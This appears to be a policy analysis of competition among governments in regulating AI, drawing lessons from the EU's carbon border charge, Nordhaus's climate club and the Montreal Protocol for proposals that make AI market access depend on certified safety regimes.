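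Crum doubts that the AI Act will repeat the GDPR's success. Privacy law dealt with familiar harms, whereas legislators do not yet know all the risks of AI. The Act mostly lays down procedures and leaves much of their content open, which makes it a poor template. Foreign politics has also turned against it, with the American government resisting EU digital rules on behalf of American companies.

He prefers the theory of experimentalist governance, in which states that share broad goals but don't know which rules will work try different ones, watch the results and copy selectively. Smuha (2021), in *From a ‘Race to AI’ to a ‘Race to AI Regulation’*, had already described a hopeful version of regulatory competition, in which governments look for the best balance between protection and innovation. A well-designed law can attract business by building customers' trust in the product and clarifying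 what companies must do. She also warned that this competition could become a race to the bottom.

On this view, it is hard to tell from counting laws whether governments are racing to regulate less. A government may relax a rule to compete with its rivals or because the rule didn't work, and the text of the new law often looks the same in either case. Learning also works best when mistakes are small and visible. States can compare ten ways of labelling AI-generated pictures and keep the best, but it makes no sense to test ways of preventing an engineered pandemic by waiting to see which one fails.

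### What happened with pollution and labour standards

Governments worried about leakage from environmental rules long before AI. Abiri cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, who concluded that such rules generally have small effects on competitiveness, with short-run losses of trade, jobs and productivity mainly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. They also found that the rules encouraged firms to invent cleaner technology, though the benefits to those firms did not seem large enough to cover the cost of complying. These findings support Abiri's claim that regulation does limited economic damage, but not the stronger claim that it pays for itself.

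Governments can respond to rivals even when few firms move. In *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (2007), the political scientist David Konisky found that American states' enforcement of federal pollution laws depended partly on what competing states did. But states did not respond only by matching cuts, which is what a race to the bottom would imply. The evidence on labour standards fits such a race better. In *A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?* (2013), Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati studied 135 countries and found that a country's standards tended to fall when standards fell elsewhere. The connection was stronger for enforcement than for the written law, and competition was strongest among countries whose standards were already weak.

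AI sales may shift to foreign producers more quickly than steel sales, because a foreign developer can serve customers over the internet without shipping anything. AI development may shift less easily than steel production, because data centres and teams of specialists are harder to move. A developer has good reason to leave a market if a rule applies only to models trained there, but little reason if it applies to everyone who sells there. The labour study also suggests looking for a race to regulate AI less in inspections and budgets as well as in statutes, but most AI laws are too new to have an enforcement record.

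### Laws that governments loosened, delayed or withheld

The EU's largest retreat in 2025 and 2026 was the Digital Omnibus on AI, which changed the AI Act before many of its duties took effect. The Council gave final approval on 29 June 2026, and rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026). That is sixteen months later than planned.

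Competition was part of the stated reason for simplifying the EU's AI rules. In the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, officials placed the proposal in an agenda "to boost Europe's competitiveness". But that agenda extends well beyond AI. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists ten such packages since February 2025, including ones on agriculture, chemicals and food safety. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives more practical reasons: late technical standards, unclear governance and higher compliance costs than expected. Companies can't easily comply with a law before the standards that explain it exist, so some delay would have made sense even without foreign rivals. The package also made the law stricter by banning apps that generate fake nude pictures of people.

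President Trump explicitly appealed to international rivalry when he moved against state AI laws in the United States. His executive order of December 2025, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens by linking American leadership in AI to national security and "dominance across many domains". The order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and restricted some federal funds for states that keep them, according to AGORA's summary, *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025) reports that the administration also considered some state laws burdensome or ideologically biased.

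The campaign achieved less than its backers wanted. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Colorado made the clearest retreat of any state when it replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026 with a weaker law based on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the old law at the time. The immediate pressure on Colorado was therefore domestic, even though the federal government justified its wider campaign partly by the need to stay ahead of other countries.

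Britain has passed no law on frontier AI, although the Labour government said in 2024 that it would seek one. In February 2025 *The Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration and because they feared it would make the country less attractive to AI companies. If the report is right, this is a clear case of a regulatory race, but it relied on unnamed sources. Crum notes that Britain did join the United States that month in declining to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, which China and every EU member supported.

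### Laws that governments tightened

American states, by contrast, enacted 131 AI bills in 2025, by an industry group's count. In August, Illinois barred AI systems from providing psychotherapy. In September, California passed a law requiring the largest frontier developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York adopted similar requirements in December, to take effect in January 2027, and Governor Kathy Hochul said her state was building on California's framework. Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026, although the same industry group had asked the governor to veto it.

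The stated purpose of these laws was to protect the public. Foreign competition came up mainly as an argument against them, as in OpenAI's submission to the federal government. New York built on California's law, as the learning theory predicts. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who plans to reintroduce a bill with much the same duties, called the states "laboratories of democracy" in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

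The states' behaviour is evidence against a strong fear of leakage. California regulated even though a company can move from there to Texas far more easily than from America to China. The evidence is limited because these laws are easy to obey, at least for frontier developers, several of which already published safety plans. A rule that delayed every new model by six months would be a harder test. Strategic fear may instead explain the contrast between Washington and the states, since the federal government, which tried to loosen the rules, has to think about China's army and governors do not.

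Party politics explains only some of the contrast. Governors of both parties called on Congress in November 2026 to leave states room to protect consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. They accepted that the federal government should handle national and international risks, which are most relevant to a border measure.

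Federal law may also become stricter. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. The original would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors. Domestic voters can therefore push a government towards regulation even when its foreign rivals have not changed.

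### Attempts to coordinate

The White House Accord of September 2026 coordinates companies, not states. Its six signatories make the same promises, which could ease the fear that a careful American developer will lose to a careless domestic rival, but no Chinese or European developer signed. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Trump called the voluntary agreement "morally binding".

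The Accord now has deadlines. The companies agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Outsiders will be able to check whether the companies have hired auditors, but they may not learn what the auditors find, because under the Accord the reports go to a committee of each company's own board. The government can press companies in other ways, including through a Federal Trade Commission investigation of several AI companies, but the Commission is enforcing existing consumer law, not the Accord.

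The United States and China have started to talk directly about AI. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to both governments' statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Bessent later said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent announced that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI.

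These steps may reduce the risk of misunderstanding, and a government that knows how its rival tests models has less reason to assume the worst. That would help most where each state is willing to be careful if the other is. But neither government has publicly promised to impose a safety rule on its own developers if the other does the same, which is what the five states in the example would need. When the two governments agreed on the incident channel in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* reports that he told other leaders at the Shenzhen summit that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Lau and colleagues note that three days before he met Xi there, the Commerce Department had moved to stop Chinese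 developers from renting restricted American chips in overseas data centres.

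## How carbon border charges and trade clubs work

Governments have negotiated over climate change for much longer than over AI, and few have accepted a cost without some assurance that others would too. Two trade measures were developed in response to this problem, and AI proposals borrow from both. The first is the EU's CBAM, a border adjustment that is now in force. The second is the climate club that Nordhaus designed in 2015, which relies on a trade penalty. No group of countries has set up a club with that penalty, so the evidence on clubs comes from economic models and an older treaty, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

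### How CBAM calculates a charge

The EU charges its own heavy industry for carbon through the Emissions Trading System (ETS). A steelworks must surrender one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. It receives some allowances free and buys the rest at auction or from other firms. CBAM puts a matching charge on imports of iron and steel, cement, fertilisers, aluminium, electricity and hydrogen, the sectors listed in The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to tighten carbon rules with new taxes on imports*. Iron and steel made up 69% of the tonnage of these imports between 2023 and 2025, according to the Turkish newspaper Dünya's *AB karbon faturasını artırdı* (2026).

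The importer, not the foreign producer, owes the charge. It first works out the embedded emissions, the greenhouse gases released in making the goods. It can declare the factory's actual emissions, which an independent verifier must confirm, or use a default value. For most products the default is the exporting country's average plus a mark-up, according to SteelOrbis' *EU strengthens CBAM with broader product coverage and stricter compliance rules*. If a country has no reliable figures, the default comes from the highest-emitting exporters. A factory cleaner than the default therefore has a reason to measure its emissions, while a dirtier one saves money by not reporting.

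The importer then needs one certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases. The European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates* gives the certificate price as the average auction price of ETS allowances, weighted by volume. It was €75.36 for the first quarter of 2026, €75.28 for the second and €82.32 for the third, according to SteelOrbis' *EU CBAM certificate price rises to €82.32 for Q3 2026* (2026). Importers cannot buy certificates until February 2027 and must surrender those they owe for 2026 by 30 September 2027. The penalty for missing certificates is €100 a tonne and will rise with consumer prices, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026).

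The importer can surrender fewer certificates if the producer has already paid a carbon price abroad. Suppose the importer buys a tonne of steel whose production emitted 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The certificate price is €80, and the mill has paid €10 per tonne of emissions at home. At the full rate, the importer owes 2 × (80 − 10), or €140. The €20 paid abroad covers a quarter of a certificate, so the importer surrenders 1.75 certificates instead of 2.

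### Why the 2026 bill is smaller

European steelworks still receive most of their allowances free. The EU began giving free allowances to such industries to protect them against leakage, but keeping these while charging imports in full would favour its own producers. It is therefore phasing out the free allowances as it phases in the import charge. Under the schedule it adopted in 2023, producers in these sectors keep 97.5% of their free allocation in 2026, 51.5% in 2030 and nothing from 2034.

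The EU hands out free allowances according to a benchmark, a standard quantity of emissions per tonne of product, and in 2026 importers deduct 97.5% of that benchmark from their own emissions. Suppose the benchmark is 1.4 tonnes, a plausible figure for steel from a blast furnace. The importer deducts 1.365 tonnes from the 2 tonnes emitted and has to cover the remaining 0.635. That costs €52.27 at the third-quarter price, or €32.27 if the whole €20 paid abroad counts. If importers instead paid 2.5% of the full charge, the tonne of steel would need 0.05 of a certificate, worth €4.12, and the €20 paid abroad would cancel the bill.

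Aluminium provides a check on this reading. In *Q3 CBAM certificate price rises to EUR82.32 as aluminium costs increase* (2026), the price-reporting agency Shanghai Metals Market estimates a third-quarter charge of about €157 per tonne of unwrought Chinese aluminium, or about 1.9 certificates. If importers paid for only 2.5% of emissions, making a tonne of the metal would have to emit 76 tonnes of carbon dioxide, far more than it does at any smelter.

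The following table applies the same rules to three steel mills that have paid no carbon price at home. It uses the third-quarter price and the assumed benchmark of 1.4.

| Emissions per tonne of steel | Charge in 2026 | Charge at the full rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 tonne | €0 | €82.32 |
| 1.4 tonnes | €2.88 | €115.25 |
| 2.0 tonnes | €52.27 | €164.64 |

A mill that cuts its emissions from 2.0 tonnes to 1.4 saves its customer €49.39 in either column. The phase-in therefore lowers the bill for producers dirtier than the benchmark without weakening their reward for becoming cleaner. Once emissions are below the benchmark, further cuts save almost nothing until the free allowances are gone.

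### Extending the charge to manufactured goods

A foreign producer can avoid CBAM by lightly processing its metal before shipping it, because the charge covers raw steel but not most products made from it. On 1 December 2026, negotiators for the Council and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to add 417 such products from January 2028 (Shah and Meijer, *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy*, 2026). The Commission had proposed 180 a year earlier. Member states lengthened the list in June, and a parliamentary committee asked for 457 in July (Infobae, *La UE acuerda extender su arancel de carbono en frontera*, 2026).

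The Commission used three tests to choose products for the extension, according to SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension*. Carbon costs must be at least 5% of the product's total cost, imports must supply at least 10% of the EU market, and production must cause at least 150,000 tonnes of emissions. The chosen goods are on average almost 80% steel and aluminium, so officials can still trace most of the carbon to a few materials. The extension would raise the value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion a year.

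Producers can also respond with what officials call resource shuffling. A company with one clean mill and one dirty one sends the clean steel to Europe and sells the dirty steel elsewhere. Its customers pay less, and the two mills emit as much as before. The December agreement strengthens the Commission's powers against this. The June text would have let the Commission single out risky combinations of product and country and demand extra evidence from importers.

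The agreement would also let the Commission temporarily exempt goods from the charge if unforeseen circumstances were severely harming the EU's internal market, or if prices there kept rising. Infobae reports that Parliament had rejected this power and wanted to spend CBAM revenue on the industries that suffered. An exemption would help European manufacturers who buy foreign steel, but producers abroad who expected one would have less reason to invest in cleaner plants. The Council and Parliament still have to adopt the agreement formally.

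### Evidence on leakage and on foreign carbon prices

No importer has bought a certificate yet, so researchers cannot measure how paying for them affects trade. Past leakage under the ETS seems to have been small. A 2019 study by Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan found no evidence of it in European manufacturing trade. But manufacturers were receiving free allowances in the years studied, so the finding is weak evidence of what would happen once they paid for every tonne. *The Global Trade and Environmental Effects of Carbon Border Tariffs* (2026) models ten world regions and finds significant leakage from the ETS if the EU has no border charge.

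A second model, in *The Global Effects of Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanisms* by Clausing, Colmer and colleagues, is more favourable to CBAM than most. It uses data on individual plants in the steel and aluminium industries, which are responsible for 11% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. A plant's emissions per tonne were unrelated to its production costs or to its country's income, so a carbon charge gives an advantage to clean plants in poor and rich countries alike. In the simulations, border charges reduce leakage, make domestic industry more competitive and help countries to act together.

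Border charges do much less to cut global emissions. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, modelled trade among 19 countries and regions in which every government chose the carbon and border taxes that suited it best. Domestic carbon taxes alone cut world emissions by 5.4%. Adding border taxes cut the remaining emissions by 1.3%, whereas a single, globally optimal carbon tax would have cut them by 37.6%. Border taxes closed only 3.4% of the gap between domestic taxes alone and the global tax.

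Border taxes did so little partly because they apply only to traded goods, and industries that trade less than 15% of their output cause over 80% of the emissions from production. The taxes also reduce demand for fossil fuels, which lowers the world price, so countries that do not tax carbon burn more. Finally, a foreign firm in the model pays according to the average emissions of its industry and country, so it gains nothing by cutting its own factory's emissions. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour acknowledge that CBAM avoids some of this problem because importers can declare a factory's actual emissions.

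A border adjustment can succeed even if it has only a small effect on world emissions. If it keeps steelmaking from leaving Europe, the EU can maintain a carbon price it might otherwise have to abandon.

CBAM could reduce emissions further if it led other governments to tax carbon. If the mill's government in the first example raised its carbon price from €10 to €80, the European importer would owe nothing, and the €140 would go to that government instead of the EU. But the government would normally have to charge the same price on the steel that its own builders and carmakers use. Raising the price is therefore attractive mainly to countries that send a large part of their output to Europe.

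Few of the largest producers sell much of their output to the EU. Dünya reports that Ukraine sold the EU 21.2 million tonnes of goods covered by its carbon border charge between 2023 and 2025, Turkey 18.3 million and China 13.2 million. China makes roughly a billion tonnes of steel a year, so even if all its covered exports had been steel, they would have been less than half a percent of its steel output over those three years.

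Consistent with this reasoning, Turkey passed a climate law in July 2025 that provides for an emissions trading system. China's case is less clear. In 2025 it extended its national carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium, all of which CBAM covers. But trading in that market had begun in July 2021, the same month the Commission proposed CBAM, and Chinese officials had listed those industries for inclusion years before the extension. CBAM may have hurried both governments, but the timing alone is not enough to establish what they would have done without it.

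### Why voluntary coalitions stay small

Nordhaus was concerned with free-riding, which remains even if no factory moves. In his simplest model, a country acting alone charges a carbon price equal to its share of the world economy multiplied by the worldwide harm from a tonne of carbon. In a world of ten equal countries, each would charge a tenth of the efficient price. With countries of their real sizes, the average price is about 12% of the efficient one.

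Countries can do better by forming a coalition, but members of a large one have an incentive to leave. Suppose all countries are identical, and each tonne emitted anywhere does $1 of harm to each of them. Each dollar added to a country's carbon price cuts its emissions by a million tonnes, and a price of *p* dollars costs it *p*²/2 million dollars. A country acting alone charges $1 per tonne, while a coalition of *m* countries charges *m* dollars because it counts the harm to all its members.

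A member that stays benefits from cuts of *m*² million tonnes and pays *m*²/2 million dollars, for a net gain of *m*²/2 million dollars. If it leaves, the other *m* − 1 members lower their price to *m* − 1 dollars, and it benefits from their cuts of (*m* − 1)² million tonnes. It also gains half a million dollars from its own $1 price. Countries outside the coalition do the same in either case, so they don't affect the comparison.

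| Coalition size | Gain from staying ($ million) | Gain from leaving ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

Two countries will stay in a coalition together, and a third is indifferent between joining and staying out. In a coalition of four or more, a member does better by leaving. Nordhaus likewise reports that when countries are identical, only coalitions of two or three are stable, however many countries there are. All ten countries would be far better off in a coalition of ten than in pairs, but that coalition will hold only if a member that leaves faces a penalty of more than $31.5 million. The members cannot easily impose this penalty by emitting more, because they would also harm one another. Nordhaus therefore looked for a penalty outside climate policy and chose tariffs.

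### Nordhaus's climate club

Members of Nordhaus's club agree on a minimum carbon price, which each can reach through a tax or a permit scheme. They trade with one another without penalty and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus does not base the tariff on the carbon in each product because a non-member harms the members through all its emissions, including those from goods it never exports. The United States, for example, burned a lot of coal to generate electricity but exported less than 1% of its electricity, so a charge on the carbon in its exports would hardly have affected its power stations.

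Nordhaus's model divides the world into 15 regions, using data for 2011. Each region joins the coalition if membership raises its own national income, after counting climate damage, the cost of cutting emissions and the effects of tariffs. A coalition counts as stable only if no group of regions could gain by joining or leaving together. He tested carbon prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a tonne with tariffs from zero to 10%, in steps of one percentage point, for 44 combinations in all.

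With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At $12.50 and $25, a tariff of about 2% was enough to bring in every region. At $50, a 5% tariff achieved over 90% of the possible gains, but with a 2% tariff the membership kept changing and averaged about three regions. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region. Nordhaus also ran the model with no tariff, starting from a coalition of the countries that had taken on binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, and the coalition broke up in every run.

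Suppose the carbon price is $25 and all the other high-income countries have joined the club. Without a tariff, the United States gains $7.0 billion a year if it stays out and loses $1.2 billion if it joins, so it stays out. With a 4% tariff, it loses $8.6 billion if it stays out and gains $35.5 billion if it joins. The tariff improves the case for joining by $52.3 billion. Most of that, $36.7 billion, is what the United States gains by imposing the tariff on countries still outside. The other $15.6 billion is the cost of facing other countries' tariffs, which it avoids by joining.

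That gain depends on a standard result in trade theory, that a large country can benefit from imposing a small tariff because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep selling there. The gain disappears if other countries retaliate, and Nordhaus assumes that they do not. His treaty would forbid retaliation, and governments would first have to amend trade law to permit the tariff. The gain also shrinks as the club grows, since fewer countries remain outside to face the tariff. Once everyone else has joined, the United States would stay in only to avoid the penalty, which Nordhaus puts at $10 billion a year for a 2% tariff.

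The club fails at high carbon prices because the cost of joining rises faster than the penalty for staying out. In Nordhaus's model, quadrupling the carbon price makes cuts four times as large, and the last tonne costs four times as much to avoid, so the net cost of joining rises about sixteenfold. For the United States, that cost would rise from $8.2 billion at a carbon price of $25 to roughly $130 billion at $100, while the cost of facing a given tariff would not change. Tariffs would therefore persuade countries to join an agreement that required moderate cuts, but not one that required much larger cuts.

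Regions also differ in what they have to lose. The European Union joined in 83% of all the combinations with a tariff, the United States in 70%, China in 63%, India in 53% and South Africa in 45%. South Africa's economy uses a lot of carbon, so it faces either expensive cuts or heavy penalties, and it is one of the few regions that the club often leaves worse off. Nordhaus offered all these figures as an extended example, not a draft treaty. He warned that governments should tie climate policy to trade only if the benefits justified the danger to the trading system.

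### What later models changed

In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model, countries outside the club can retaliate. A few founding members move first, and the other countries then decide whether to join, knowing that members will set tariffs and export taxes to gain as much as they can at outsiders' expense. For each group of founders, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour looked for the highest carbon price at which every country would still join.

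| Founding members | Highest carbon price that everyone accepts | Cut in world emissions |
|---|---|---|
| EU | $36 | 13.4% |
| EU and United States | $53 | 18.6% |
| EU, United States and China | $89 | 28.0% |

The efficient price in this model is $156, which would cut emissions by 41.0%. A club founded by the EU alone would achieve about a third of that cut, and one with all three founders about two thirds. Retaliation therefore does not stop the club from cutting emissions in this model, but the size of the cut depends heavily on who founds it. As of late 2026 the United States has no national carbon price, so the first row is the closest to current politics.

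Countries that trade the most with the members join first. If the EU and the United States found the club, Brazil, Canada, South Korea and Turkey are among the first to join. China and Indonesia join only after most others, and Australia and India join last. Each new member enlarges the club's market and increases the penalty for staying out. If a few middle-sized economies refuse early, their refusal could therefore matter more than one would expect from their emissions alone.

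Bourany (2025), in *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements*, is less optimistic about universal membership. He chose the members, the carbon price and the tariff together to make the world as a whole as well off as possible. His best club has a carbon price of $110 a tonne, imposes a 50% tariff on outsiders and leaves out Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria, Iran and some former Soviet countries. Even an unlimited tariff can take away no more than a country's gains from trade. These countries earn so much from fossil fuels, and gain so little from other trade, that no tariff on their other goods would persuade them to accept that carbon price.

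The two results can be reconciled, because Farrokhi and Lashkaripour lowered the carbon price until every country would join, whereas Bourany accepted a few absentees in return for a higher price among the members. His tariff is also ten times the 5% that Nordhaus needed at a carbon price of $50. When he added tariffs on oil and gas exports, the producers joined too, because a penalty works better when it falls on what an outsider most wants to sell.

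Bourany also found that if a club replaced its 50% tariff with a charge on the carbon in imports, as CBAM does, it would have to charge $1,250 a tonne to put as much pressure on outsiders. Producing a dollar's worth of goods typically emits about 0.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so at the members' own carbon price of $110 a tonne, the charge would add 3.3 cents. A border adjustment that matches domestic costs is therefore far too small to work as a penalty, at least for the average product.

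Retaliation can help or hurt the club in his model. If outsiders answer with tariffs of their own, countries have more reason to leave a club that combines a high carbon price with moderate tariffs. But a club that is already large can threaten a trade war that outsiders would lose badly, and so demand more of them. Both models assume that governments maximise national income. A government too proud to give in to foreign pressure would behave differently.

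Economists continue to propose new versions of the climate club. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (Tarr, 2026) proposes that members commit to net-zero emissions by 2050 and impose high, rising import tariffs and export taxes on carbon-intensive goods traded with non-members. Members could use any domestic policy that trade law allows. Governments have been more cautious. The Climate Club that the G7 launched in December 2022 promotes cooperation on industrial emissions but does not penalise countries that stay out.

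### The Montreal Protocol

Governments did once put a threat of this kind in an environmental treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987. They agreed to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and halons, ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosols and fire extinguishers. Under Article 4, members had to stop importing the chemicals from countries outside the treaty in 1990 and stop exporting the chemicals to them in 1993. Members also had to draw up a list of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and stop importing those from non-members. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it was obeying the treaty's limits.

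These restrictions protected against leakage and penalized non-members. A chemical company could not move its CFC plant to a non-member and sell back to its old customers. A country that stayed out would lose its supply of the chemicals from members, and its manufacturers would lose export markets. The treaty came into force only when at least 11 countries that together made up two thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the first members were sure to form a large market.

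Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it. Nordhaus cites a review of environmental treaties by the economist Scott Barrett, who found that very few got countries to do much more than they would have done alone, and that those few included external penalties. Defenders of the protocol's trade restrictions usually cite South Korea, which sold cars, refrigerators and electronics to treaty members and joined in 1992.

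Other countries had different reasons. The American government estimated in the 1980s that the United States would gain by cutting CFCs even if no other country did, mainly because fewer Americans would get skin cancer. Like the state in the earlier example that bore 30% of the harm, it had reason to regulate alone. The cost was also modest. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and chemical companies were already developing substitutes to sell.

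China and India at first refused to join the treaty without funding, even though it already included trade restrictions. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. These countries also had ten more years to comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The trade bans were taking effect in the same years, so nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the threat from that of the payment. But the sequence suggests that the threat alone was not enough to persuade two large countries with big domestic markets.

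Members seldom had to impose the threatened restrictions, because almost every country joined. The threat may have been very effective, or most countries may have wanted to join anyway. The restrictions most likely brought in middle-sized exporters and reassured members that their industries would not lose business to outsiders. They probably did less to persuade China and India, or the United States, which needed little persuading.

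Article 4 also required members to consider banning products that non-members had made with CFCs but that no longer contained any, such as electronic parts cleaned with CFC solvents. In 1993 members decided that this was not feasible, since customs officers could detect CFCs in a refrigerator but could not tell whether a circuit board had been made with them. The proposal by Trager and colleagues to bar goods whose supply chains embody AI would raise the same difficulty.

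### A common unit, traded goods and a large market

CBAM and the Montreal Protocol both depend on a unit that makes different products comparable. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whether it comes from a cement kiln or a steelworks, so the EU can charge both the same price per tonne. The Protocol's negotiators weighted each chemical by its power to destroy ozone. CFC-11 and CFC-12 counted as 1 and CFC-115 as 0.6, and a country could choose which CFCs to cut first. Halons had a separate limit. Nordhaus preferred a carbon price to national emission quotas for a related reason. Governments can bargain over one number more easily than over a separate quota for each country.

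The two also apply to goods that customs officers can stop. The Protocol had the easier task, because the harmful substance itself crossed the border. Carbon dioxide is emitted in the exporting country, so the EU needs factory records, verifiers and default values to estimate it. It also has to add products to the list as producers find ways around it. Nordhaus's tariff avoids this work because it applies to everything a non-member exports, so officials need to know only where the goods came from.

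Each measure also needs a market that exporters cannot easily replace. The countries that started the ozone treaty accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. A climate club founded by the EU alone could sustain a carbon price of only $36, compared with $89 if the United States and China were also founders. A border adjustment can work with a smaller market because it only has to protect sales within that market.

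Adjusting for a domestic cost therefore takes more measurement than imposing a club's uniform tariff. Officials have to estimate a quantity for every shipment to make the adjustment, but the tariff requires only one yes-or-no judgement about each exporting country. The tariff is simpler to apply at the border, but it depends much more on whoever decides which countries qualify.

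## Proposals to make AI market access depend on safety rules

Trager and colleagues make the fullest proposal so far for tying trade in AI to safety. A new body, the International AI Organization, would decide which countries qualify for market access. The European Union's AI Act, part of which is already in force, instead sets conditions for individual developers, models and systems. These are entry conditions that put no price on unsafe AI, so they are not border adjustments.

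### How the International AI Organization would work

The organisation would set minimum standards for regulating civilian AI and check whether each state's laws and regulators met them. Trager and colleagues sketch a standard under which states would require three licences. A developer would need the first to build and release any model above a compute threshold (they gave 10^24 FLOP as an example). They expected to adjust this figure, which would now cover many models well behind the frontier. A company would need a second licence to train large models at all, and would have to show that its systems were secure. The operator of a data centre with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would need a third, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

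Before certifying a state, the organisation would assess both whether it had passed a statute and whether its regulators could enforce it. A small state without such regulators could ask the organisation to inspect its companies, but the state would still punish violations.

The organisation would certify states instead of companies, partly to protect secrets. An inspector who learns enough about a frontier model to judge its safety may also learn how to build it. If American officials inspect American laboratories, an international body's staff do not need access to them. However, a state's certificate is poor evidence about any particular product. A developer in an uncertified state would lose its foreign customers however careful it was, and a careless developer would keep selling abroad from a certified state until its own regulator caught it.

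Participating states would allow the import or sale of "relevant AI products" only if every jurisdiction in the supply chain was certified. Trager and colleagues do not settle how far this rule extends. In one passage, they propose that any AI used to develop a product must come from a certified jurisdiction. Customs officers would then have to refuse a car if an engineer had designed its brakes with a model from an uncertified jurisdiction, which they could not detect by inspecting the car. The members of the Montreal Protocol gave up on a similar rule for circuit boards. A ban limited to models and AI services would be easier to enforce and would still cover most of what frontier developers sell.

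States could also refuse to export chips, models and other inputs to uncertified jurisdictions. Trager and colleagues suggest copying the "no undercut" policy of existing export-control groups, which stops a buyer from shopping around for a willing seller. This part of the plan is optional. A certificate would not guarantee a sale, because governments could still refuse for other reasons.

The United States briefly sorted whole countries in this way. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control and divided the world into three tiers, with 18 close allies in the top one, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The Trump administration abandoned the plan that May. The tiers reflected how far Washington trusted each country with the technology, not how well the country regulated its own developers, so a government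 could not have moved up by passing a safety law alone.

The same problem could arise with certification if the organisation were a club of allies. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) contrasts the Global Partnership on AI with China's initiatives. The Partnership, founded in 2020 mostly by advanced economies, defines itself by its members' shared democratic values. China's initiatives stress openness, equality and respect for sovereignty, and seek wide membership. If each camp certified its own members, the bans would divide the market by alliance, and neither superpower would gain access to the other's customers by regulating better. Trager and colleagues accept that a small group may have to start the regime, but they want it to expand and warn that a club would have less legitimacy with the states outside it.

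### Whether states would enforce the ban on one another

A country that punishes another for breaking an agreement usually suffers some harm itself, while every member benefits, so each would rather leave the punishing to others. Trager and colleagues propose certifying a state only if it bans uncertified AI. A state that kept buying from an uncertified supplier would then lose its own access to the other members' markets. They argue that this reverses the usual problem "to some extent", because enforcement becomes the default and states would have to act together to avoid it.

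The argument depends on how many states enforce the rule. Suppose, for illustration, that ten equal states are certified, that trade in AI products with each partner is worth 3 a year to each of them, and that trade with an uncertified outsider would be worth 5. A ban ends trade in both directions. If the other nine states enforce the rule, a state that deals with the outsider gains 5 and loses 27, so it does better by enforcing the rule too. If none of the others enforces it, a state that enforced it alone would have to ban them all and would lose 32. A state does better by enforcing the rule only if at least six of the other nine do.

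The requirement therefore turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which general enforcement and general neglect are both stable. This is an improvement, but it helps only once most members have started to enforce.

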